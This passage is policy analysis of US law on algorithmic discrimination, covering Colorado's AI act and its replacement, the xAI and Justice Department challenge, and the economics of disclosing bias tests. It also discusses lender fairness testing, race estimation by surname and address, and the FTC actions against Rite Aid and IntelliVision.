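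The case for such a law is that a rejected applicant cannot see how a system treats other people, while the developer can test for racial disparities and the deployer can monitor for them. A duty of care also applies earlier than an ordinary discrimination lawsuit, which comes only after somebody has been harmed and found evidence. Because the duty covers foreseeable risks, a developer could not easily defend itself by saying it had never checked for bias.

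Even Jared Polis, the governor who signed the act, complained in his signing statement that it regulated the results of AI systems regardless of intent. He urged legislators to reconsider this before the act took effect.

### Intent and effect in US discrimination law

Polis was referring to the long-standing distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, such as rejecting somebody for being Black. Disparate impact arises when a neutral practice excludes far more people from one group and the organisation cannot justify it. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in 1971, in a case against Duke Power, which required a high school diploma or test scores for jobs where neither had been shown to matter. Congress wrote the principle into Title VII, the employment discrimination law, in 1991.

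This distinction matters a great deal for AI. Suppose a hiring program never receives an applicant's race but marks down anyone who has been out of work, which affects Black applicants more often. Nobody intended to discriminate, so a rejected applicant would have little chance of proving disparate treatment. If the applicant claimed disparate impact instead, the employer would have to show that the practice was job-related and necessary.

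In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop giving priority to disparate impact cases. He argued in the order that the doctrine pushes employers to take race into account, and the Justice Department repeated that argument in its 2026 opinion on the hiring guidelines. After the order, the EEOC, which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close pending complaints based on disparate impact. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed dropping the doctrine from its lending rules.

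A month later the Justice Department removed it from the rules for organisations it funds, including many police forces. Only the government could enforce those rules, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue under them. The change therefore closed one federal route for challenging a police face recognition system with an unintended racial gap. The order had less effect on employment law itself, because a president cannot repeal Title VII.

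### The challenge to Colorado

Colorado's act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* explains. On 9 April, Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued to block it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* summarises six constitutional claims, including free speech and equal protection. Mealey’s *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026) quotes the complaint, in which xAI accused the state of trying to "embed the State’s preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems".

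The federal government joined the case two weeks later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) makes two main objections. The act required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, which the department believed pressured them to discriminate by race. It also exempted some efforts to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination, so in the department's view it banned discrimination against some groups but allowed it against others.

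The second objection has some force, but the department overstated the exemption's breadth by calling it a carve-out for discriminatory algorithms. The act exempted the use of AI to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants for those purposes. An employer could have used AI to advertise to more Black candidates, but the text did not plainly allow the employer to reject white ones. The same part of the act exempted companies' own tests for discrimination.

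On the first objection, the act covered only unlawful impact and required reasonable care, so a gap between groups with a good justification would not have violated the act. The government argued in its complaint that companies afraid of being sued would adjust their systems until the gaps disappeared, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". Some companies probably would have done this, since equal selection rates are easier to defend than a technical argument about job performance.

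Brett Shumate, a senior department lawyer, added that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results". That can happen, but it depends on what caused the gap in results between groups. Suppose 10% of borrowers in one group and 15% in another fail to repay, and a model predicts both rates correctly. If the developer changed the predictions so that both groups had the same average, they would be wrong for at least one group. But when the gap arises because face recognition software mistakenly matches Black strangers, fixing it makes the software more accurate. The hospital score also became a better guide to illness when its developer reduced the bias.

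### Federal pressure on state AI laws

The intervention was part of a wider campaign against state regulation. In December 2025 Trump signed an order creating an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the administration published a framework for federal legislation. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* treats the Colorado case as consistent with the order and the framework.

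An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law. Congress can override one, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Congress does not seem to have passed a general law overriding state AI laws as of early December 2026.

Colorado repealed and replaced its 2024 AI act before it took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, reflected in the federal campaign and the EU's own delay. A bipartisan legislative committee recommended a narrower law, which Governor Polis signed on 14 May. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad support in both parties.

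### What replaced it

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* is mainly about telling people when software influences a decision. It leaves out the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments, as Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* notes. From 1 January 2027, a developer must give each deployer:

- the system's intended uses and known harmful uses;
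- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them;
- its known limitations and risks;
- instructions for using and monitoring it, and for human review;
- the information that the deployer needs to explain decisions to people.

Developers do not have to make any of this public, and the list does not include error rates or selection rates by race. The duty to disclose limitations and risks covers only known ones, so a developer would have to disclose a racial gap it has measured, but not one it has missed because it never tested for it.

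Colorado is also writing detailed rules, and it asked for views on what developers should disclose about testing, according to Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots*. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), said developers should tell deployers how to monitor a system, including by analysing aggregate data where appropriate, but did not call for developers to provide results by racial group.

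Deployers must tell people in advance that they use such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the software's role. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision. Under the August draft, the deployer would also have to give the main reasons and any score. This could help an applicant whose record contains a mistake, but it would not reveal a racial gap.

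Colorado's law covers more hiring tools than New York's does. A system is covered if its output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, even if the employer gives other criteria equal weight. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to an October revision that would presume such influence whenever the reviewer saw the output and the decision agreed with it. He argues that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer may reach the same answer independently. He is right about the logic, but only the employer knows how its staff reached a decision, and the draft lets the employer rebut the presumption with evidence.

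The law does not cover developers of general chatbots if nobody markets or sets up the chatbot for these decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. It does cover a company that builds a hiring product on a language model. Under the August draft, such a company would also have to obtain the original developer's documentation, as far as possible, and pass it on to its customers. The law exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees. Most of its duties also do not apply to hospitals and health insurers covered by federal privacy law, except in employment.

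The Colorado law's section on liability may be its strongest incentive for developers to test. If somebody wins a case under the state's existing discrimination laws, the court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer. Suppose an employer used a hiring tool as its developer intended, and the court awards $1 million and finds the developer 60% at fault. The developer's share is $600,000, and a contract that makes either party cover the other's share is void. Both therefore have a reason to look for racial gaps in the tool's results before a case reaches court.

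### When Colorado can enforce it

Enforcement of the law may begin later than its start date. On 27 April the court approved a request from the parties to suspend enforcement. The order, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reproduces, covers the 2024 act and any replacement passed in the same session. xAI has 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction. The attorney general cannot investigate or penalise any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

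If the state adopted the rules on 15 December, for example, xAI would have until 12 January to file, and a ruling could take months. The order also covers violations by others, but it does not stop people from suing under the discrimination laws, so the new rules on dividing fault can still matter from January.

The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* set comments to close on 26 October, unless the hearing ran longer. In *A view from DC* on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date, but final rules do not seem to have appeared by early December. In October, EPIC, a privacy group, and two consumer organisations called for stronger rules. The Chamber wants at least 12 months after publication to comply. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general has promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional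 violations" at first.

Even without the court order, enforcement might be light. Only the attorney general can enforce the new disclosure duties, and until 2030 he must give a company 60 days to correct any violation he thinks can be corrected, unless it is knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. New York's experience suggests that an agency with so few people will find few violations on its own.

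### What this means for a developer

Employers and developers in the United States now have less reason to fear a federal investigation into an unintended racial gap. They still face private lawsuits over hiring, in which their own test results could become evidence.

Acting on the result of a bias test also carries a legal risk. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that New Haven had intentionally discriminated by throwing out a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates did well. The court's reason was that the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case if it had kept the results. Title VII also forbids employers from using different cut-off scores for different races.

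Developers still have safer ways to repair a system. Suppose a developer finds before launch that its program recommends 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.70. Lowering the cut-off for Black applicants alone would be unlawful in hiring. But the developer may find that gaps in employment history don't help predict who does the job well. If the program stops using them for all applicants and then recommends 49% of white and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio rises to 0.92. Nobody's score depends on their race, and the program predicts just as well. Pymetrics used a similar method when it searched for fairer combinations of game results before release. This approach still carries some legal risk, because the federal government might object to a developer choosing a model for its racial results.

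Other states' laws can also give companies a reason to test. California's rules on automated decisions also begin on 1 January 2027. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, businesses must generally let people opt out of such decisions or appeal to a human. There is an exception for hiring tools that are used solely to assess people's ability to do the job and that work for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer that wants to rely on this exception needs evidence that its tool meets these conditions.

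For a developer that also sells in Europe, the EU's duties may matter most. Once it has to examine its data for bias there, repeating the test for American customers costs less. But it would need new test data, because a hiring tool that is fair to ethnic minorities in Germany may still be unfair to Black applicants in Colorado. The developer could also sell different versions in the two markets, or leave the European results out of its American documents.

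## Why developers test and publish, or do not

Neither the EU nor Colorado makes developers publish error rates by race, so a developer that measures a racial gap can usually keep the figures private. Market pressure might still lead developers to publish, because those with good results have a reason to advertise them, and buyers should then become suspicious of those that publish nothing.

### How silence could give a company away

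Suppose five companies sell face recognition software of different quality, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Each company knows its own number, and buyers know only the range. If nobody publishes test results, buyers expect the average, 3, from each company, so the companies at 4 and 5 gain by publishing. Buyers can then work out that the silent companies are at 1, 2 or 3, an average of 2, so the company at 3 publishes as well. The average of the remaining two is 1.5, so the company at 2 publishes, and only the worst company stays silent.

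Economists call this unravelling, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) traces it to a 1981 paper by Paul Milgrom. If unravelling worked for AI systems, legislators would only have to stop companies from lying about their results. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) lists the main conditions for it: outsiders can verify the results, and checking and publishing them costs little.

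They also tested the argument in a laboratory. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. Over 45 rounds, with players switching roles at random, many guessers consistently guessed too high when the first player said nothing, so players with middle numbers had little to gain by reporting them.

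Players guessed more accurately when the researchers told them how often people with each number had reported it. A regulator could publish similar figures about AI developers, but only if it had seen the results the developers kept from the public.

### Untested or hiding something?

The guessers knew that the other player had seen the number, but a buyer often cannot tell whether a developer has tested its system by race. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show that this uncertainty stops the unravelling, because a silent company may have no results.

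Suppose there are now ten companies, two at each level of quality, and only one of each pair has tested its software. If the tested companies at 3, 4 and 5 publish, seven companies stay silent: the five that never tested, and the tested ones at 1 and 2. The average quality of these seven is 18/7, or about 2.6, so the tested company at 2 does better by staying silent, the one at 3 does better by publishing, and no company has a reason to change its decision. The two companies that know their software is bad can't be told apart from the five that never tested.

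The argument also assumes that the buyer cares about the result. An employer that buys a biased hiring tool may lose some good candidates, but the rejected applicants bear most of the harm and have no say in the purchase. British police chiefs likewise lowered their face search threshold to get more leads, while the risk of a false match fell on other people. The problem is worse when buyers don't know that a tool could be biased. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) presents a model in which a seller is less likely to disclose a harmful feature when more of its customers are unaware that the harm is possible.

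Even a company with good results may keep them private. Jin and her colleagues cite a theory that disclosing good results now makes it harder for a company to explain its silence later, when the results may be bad. This could matter a great deal for developers of language models, who sometimes release a new version within weeks of the last one.

### When a duty to publish discourages testing

Making disclosure compulsory can lead companies to test less. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, concluded that a seller will test and disclose if disclosure is voluntary, but may fail to do so if it is mandatory.

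Suppose a developer thinks its system is equally likely to be fair or biased. Publishing a good result would bring in $1 million, publishing a bad one would cost $1 million, publishing nothing would change nothing, and the test costs $100,000. If the developer can hide a bad result, it can expect to gain $500,000 minus the $100,000 cost of the test, or $400,000, so it runs the test. If it has to publish whatever it finds, the possible gain and loss cancel out and it can expect to lose the $100,000, so it doesn't run the test or learn whether its system is biased.

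Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, because compulsory disclosure makes more of the existing results public but voluntary disclosure can produce more results. They add that if the government could also regulate testing perfectly, it should require disclosure. A law that requires disclosure should therefore also require testing. Colorado's new law requires developers to disclose known risks but not to look for any, which gives developers who fear bad results a reason not to test.

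These models do not measure how many AI developers have avoided a test for this reason. They also assume that the buyer is the person harmed, so they probably overstate how much voluntary disclosure helps a job applicant or a suspect.

### What makes lenders test

US lenders have had to avoid discrimination for about 50 years, and for most of that time they have used statistical models to decide who gets credit. Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about how lenders check those models for bias (*The Fair Lending Model*, 2026).

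Every interviewee at a lender covered by the law described a team responsible for this. A typical lender first rates a new model by how directly it affects customers. Staff then look for inputs that could stand in for race, and some lenders sort inputs into green, yellow and red lists. For the riskiest models, such as those that approve loans, staff also compare results between groups. If the gap is large, the team looks for a less discriminatory model that predicts nearly as well. Most interviewees said their firms searched by removing one input at a time and retraining. A few firms built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those performing within 1–2% of the best.

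Interviewees said lenders test because of legal risk. One lawyer said that without it "we wouldn't even do this review". Interviewees worried more about government examiners than about lawsuits, because examiners visit regularly and inspect a lender's records even if nobody has complained. The agency that enforces the law on hiring discrimination, by contrast, mostly waits for complaints. This difference may be a large part of why lenders test more than employers do.

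However, the examinations are confidential, so the system has produced a lot of testing but very little publication. Lenders can be more candid with the regulator as a result, but customers and researchers learn almost nothing.

Lenders do not agree on how to test. Interviewees described different measures of bias and different limits on how much accuracy a lender should give up for a smaller racial gap. One engineer was not sure they had seen two institutions do it the same way. Executives usually make the final decision and can overrule the team. Some firms accepted no loss of accuracy, and one interviewee described modellers who insisted that "a .000001 change in the AUC" (an accuracy score with a maximum of 1) was meaningful. Another said that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, but would not accept a loss of that size to reduce a racial gap.

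The study did not include small lenders, and interviewees may have described their own work too favourably. The interviews also predate the latest changes in federal policy. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since finalised its rule removing disparate impact from its lending regulations, although courts have consistently found that the underlying law still covers it. If examiners stop asking about unintended gaps, some lenders will probably stop looking for them.

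Companies outside lending do less. In 2019 Kenneth Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 people working on commercial AI products and surveyed 267, and found that many teams had no data on the race or sex of individual users. McKane Andrus and colleagues heard similar complaints from 38 practitioners in 2021, some of whom questioned whether a private company should guess anyone's race. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) still found that checks were inconsistent and often improvised, and only three of its participants reported using explicit measures of fairness.

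Auditors lack a common standard too. Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed 152 people in the field in 2022 and recommended that the law require independent audits and disclosure of their main findings. *Audit Cards* (2025) more modestly proposes a checklist of what auditors should report, including how they were paid, what their contract kept them from disclosing, and who reviewed the work. Readers could then judge whether an audit was independent even where no law defines independence.

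Cost is another barrier, but it varies by system. An employer already has its applicants' results and needs only their race, while a face recognition developer may have to recruit people to photograph. Sony spent roughly $380 per person on its photographs. At that rate, a test with 1,000 people from each of four groups would cost about $1.5 million.

### Guessing race from a name and an address

Lenders rarely know their customers' race, except for mortgages, where applicants may state it. Many therefore estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods:

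P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(address | race)

The first term on the right is the share of people with that surname who belong to the racial group. The second is the share of the group's members who live in that neighbourhood. The tester multiplies the two for each group and then scales the results to add up to 100%, as the symbol ∝ indicates.

Suppose 40% of people with a customer's surname are Black and 60% are white. The customer's neighbourhood is home to 30 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 5 of every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying these figures gives 0.4 × 30 = 12 for Black and 0.6 × 5 = 3 for white, so the probability that the customer is Black is 12/(12 + 3), or 80%.

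The method makes mistakes, and they can shrink or exaggerate a gap. Imagine a lender that approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black ones:

| | Approved, Black or labelled Black | Approved, white or labelled white | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True race | 60% | 80% | 0.75 |
| Estimated race, errors unrelated to approval | 64% | 78% | 0.82 |
| Estimated race, errors linked to neighbourhood | 50% | 79% | 0.63 |

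In the second row, 20% of the people labelled Black are really white, and 10% of those labelled white are really Black. These errors make the two groups' measured approval rates more alike, so a lender that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it.

The third row has 900 white and 200 Black applicants. Half of the Black applicants live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, and the lender approves 50% of them. It approves 70% of the other half. If BISG classifies only the first half as Black, it leaves out the half with the higher approval rate, and the approval gap looks larger than it is.

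A lender cannot tell from the estimates alone which of these is happening. It could ask a sample of customers to state their race and compare the answers with the estimates. Yet Black and colleagues found that the availability of BISG discourages lenders from collecting people's own answers. Lending law requires lenders that collect these answers to test for discrimination, which may add to their reluctance. BISG also estimates only race and ethnicity, so it does not help with disability.

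Some of the privacy problem has a technical solution. Suppose each job applicant records their race as 1 for Black and 0 otherwise, then splits it into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, such as 734 and −733. The employer gets one number and an auditor gets the other. Neither can work out the applicant's race, but if each adds up its numbers for the selected applicants, the two totals add up to the number of Black people selected. They can do the same for everyone who applied to calculate the selection rate for Black applicants. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) examines whether people would accept this kind of monitoring, in which nobody stores a candidate's full personal data. This monitoring still requires that enough applicants answer and that the two parties don't pool their numbers for individuals.

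### When a test result becomes evidence

One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate could add to a firm's legal risk. Lenders often write a memo for regulators describing a model's racial gap, any fairer alternatives the firm found, and why it did not use them. The contents of such a memo are close to what plaintiffs have to prove in a disparate impact lawsuit.

Because using race to repair a model is also legally risky, many lenders keep data on race away from the people who build models. Some builders cannot see the results of the bias test. An engineer described colleagues who "would just be told to change the model" without learning what was wrong. One lender lets its builders run an automatic bias check but limits how often, because someone who ran it 150 times might work out by trial and error what the firm is trying to keep from them.

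Other lenders have decided they may use race to choose among finished models, as long as no model uses it to score a customer. Black and her colleagues think the industry exaggerates the legal risk and that its caution keeps it using outdated methods. The federal government has recently opposed race-conscious adjustments, which makes that caution easier to understand.

Legislators could protect companies that test in good faith. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against lending discrimination, already does this in a limited way. A lender can keep the results of a voluntary self-test out of court if it acts to correct any likely violation. But the protection covers only tests that create new information, such as sending Black and white testers to ask about the same loan. It does not cover a statistical analysis of existing loan files, which is how a lender would normally check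 a model.

Broader protection would probably lead to more testing, but it would also hide the best evidence from people who have suffered discrimination. A company could test, find a large gap, make a token fix and keep the record secret. Legislators could reduce that danger by protecting only the test report, so that people who sue can still obtain the underlying data and run their own analysis. Legislators could also end the protection if the company does not close the gap by a deadline. Courts would still have to decide what counts as good faith.

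Several lenders wanted the regulator to simply set a number for how much accuracy they should give up. This would settle many internal arguments, but it might also stop firms from trying methods better than the approved one. A few firms try such methods now because the rules are vague.

### Rite Aid and IntelliVision

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has punished one company for using face recognition it had not tested and another for advertising software as unbiased without evidence.

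The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC (2023) alleged that the company never asked either of its two suppliers for accuracy tests and ran none itself. The first supplier's contract disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance".

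Staff recorded thousands of false matches. One person's picture set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles. In another case, staff called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture they had described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

Rite Aid employees had not recorded an outcome for about two-thirds of alerts, so the FTC could not calculate error rates by race and relied on indirect evidence. Alerts in mostly Black or Asian areas were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores, and low-scoring alerts were more often wrong. Areas where white people were not the largest group also had about 60% of the shops with face recognition, but only about 20% of all Rite Aid shops.

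The settlement barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the pictures and any algorithms built from them, according to the FTC. The company said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations, which it said concerned a pilot in a limited number of shops (Rite Aid, 2023). The settlement came more than three years after the programme ended, and its listed terms included no fine. By October 2025 the bankrupt chain had closed all its shops (Retail TouchPoints, *Bankrupt Rite Aid Closes Last of its Brick-and-Mortar Stores*, 2025). The case is still a warning to other deployers, because the FTC treated the failure to test as part of the offence, so Rite Aid could not plead ignorance.

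IntelliVision, a Californian developer, advertised face recognition with "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* alleges that the company had no tests to support this. IntelliVision had submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and NIST's public results showed different error rates by sex and region of birth. The company also claimed to have trained its software on millions of faces, but it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and variations generated from them.

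The FTC's final order forbids IntelliVision from claiming that its software is free of bias unless reliable tests support the claim. The order lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. The FTC says each violation can cost up to $51,744.

In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) supported the charge because IntelliVision had used the word "bias" without explaining it, and a reasonable customer could take "zero bias" to mean equal error rates. A company therefore has to be able to support every reasonable reading of its claim. Ferguson wrote that he was not voting to define bias as unequal error rates.

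IntelliVision's offence was its advertising claim about racial bias. A rival with the same racial gap that made no such claim would have broken no rule in this case, and IntelliVision itself could comply by deleting a few sentences from its website. This kind of enforcement makes honest claims more believable, which the unravelling argument requires, but it does nothing to make companies publish their error rates if they have chosen not to.

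### Twitter publishes a bias it had missed

In 2018 Twitter began cropping photographs in its feed with an algorithm that predicted where people would look first and centred the picture there. In 2020 users posted examples in which it seemed to centre pictures on white faces rather than Black ones.

Twitter had tested its image-cropping algorithm for racial bias before launch and found none, but had not published the test. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) calls the failure to publish an oversight. It says Twitter tested each pair of groups 200 times, each time putting one face from each group into an image and recording which face the algorithm chose.

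Two hundred trials were too few, because the share of choices that go to one group then has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If the algorithm really chose white faces 54% of the time, the expected *z* would be only about 1.1. If Twitter had published the method in 2018, a reader could have pointed this out.

Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports a larger test, which did find a 4% difference from equal treatment in favour of white people over Black people. The difference was 7% among women and 2% among men. The company released its code and stopped automatically cropping standard-sized photographs on phones. It concluded that people should decide for themselves how to crop a picture, even if the algorithm treated groups equally.

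Twitter then offered prizes to outsiders who could find other harms. The contest ran for a week and drew more than 30 entries, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, received $3,500 for showing that the algorithm favoured slim, young faces with lighter or warmer-toned skin (PetaPixel's *Twitter’s Algorithm Found to Favor Photos of Young, Pretty White People*, 2021). Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* reports that the second- and third-place entries found bias against people with white or grey hair and in favour of English over Arabic script. Twitter's published tests had covered race and sex, so the contest found problems the company had not been looking for.

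Twitter deserves credit for publishing, but it had unusually little to lose, for three reasons that do not apply to a company that sells hiring software. Anyone could test Twitter's cropping algorithm by posting a picture, so silence would not have kept the problem secret. Twitter could replace the algorithm without losing important income. And a badly cropped photograph is less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a rejected loan.

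### What buyers can demand

A buyer can press developers to disclose error rates by race by refusing to deal with any that do not. A developer then loses the contract whether it is hiding a bad result or never ran a test. The Federation of American Scientists recommends using government purchasing rules to make face recognition companies take part in public evaluations and release the results. It considers this a strong way to influence companies because governments run criminal investigations and therefore buy the systems police use. The same rules could require companies to describe their training data without publishing the photographs.

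Publicity alone has had mixed results. The federation examined eight companies that had each sent NIST at least four versions of their software. Some had greatly reduced the ratio between groups' false positive rates within two or three years. Others had not, and for some of them the ratio had grown even as overall accuracy improved. The chief scientist of one leading company told the federation that NIST's tests had helped it find and reduce racial gaps. Companies that ignored similar results might respond to losing a sale.

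Purchasing rules work best for large buyers. A police force or a national health service can insist on a test, but a small employer will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. Strict requirements may also favour big suppliers that can afford testing, unless a public body runs the tests for everyone.

A useful contract would require the developer to report the number of people tested and the error rates for each group at the threshold the buyer plans to use, and to retest after each major update. It should also let the buyer publish the results. Otherwise a developer can satisfy each customer with a confidential report, and the people the system is used on will not see the figures.
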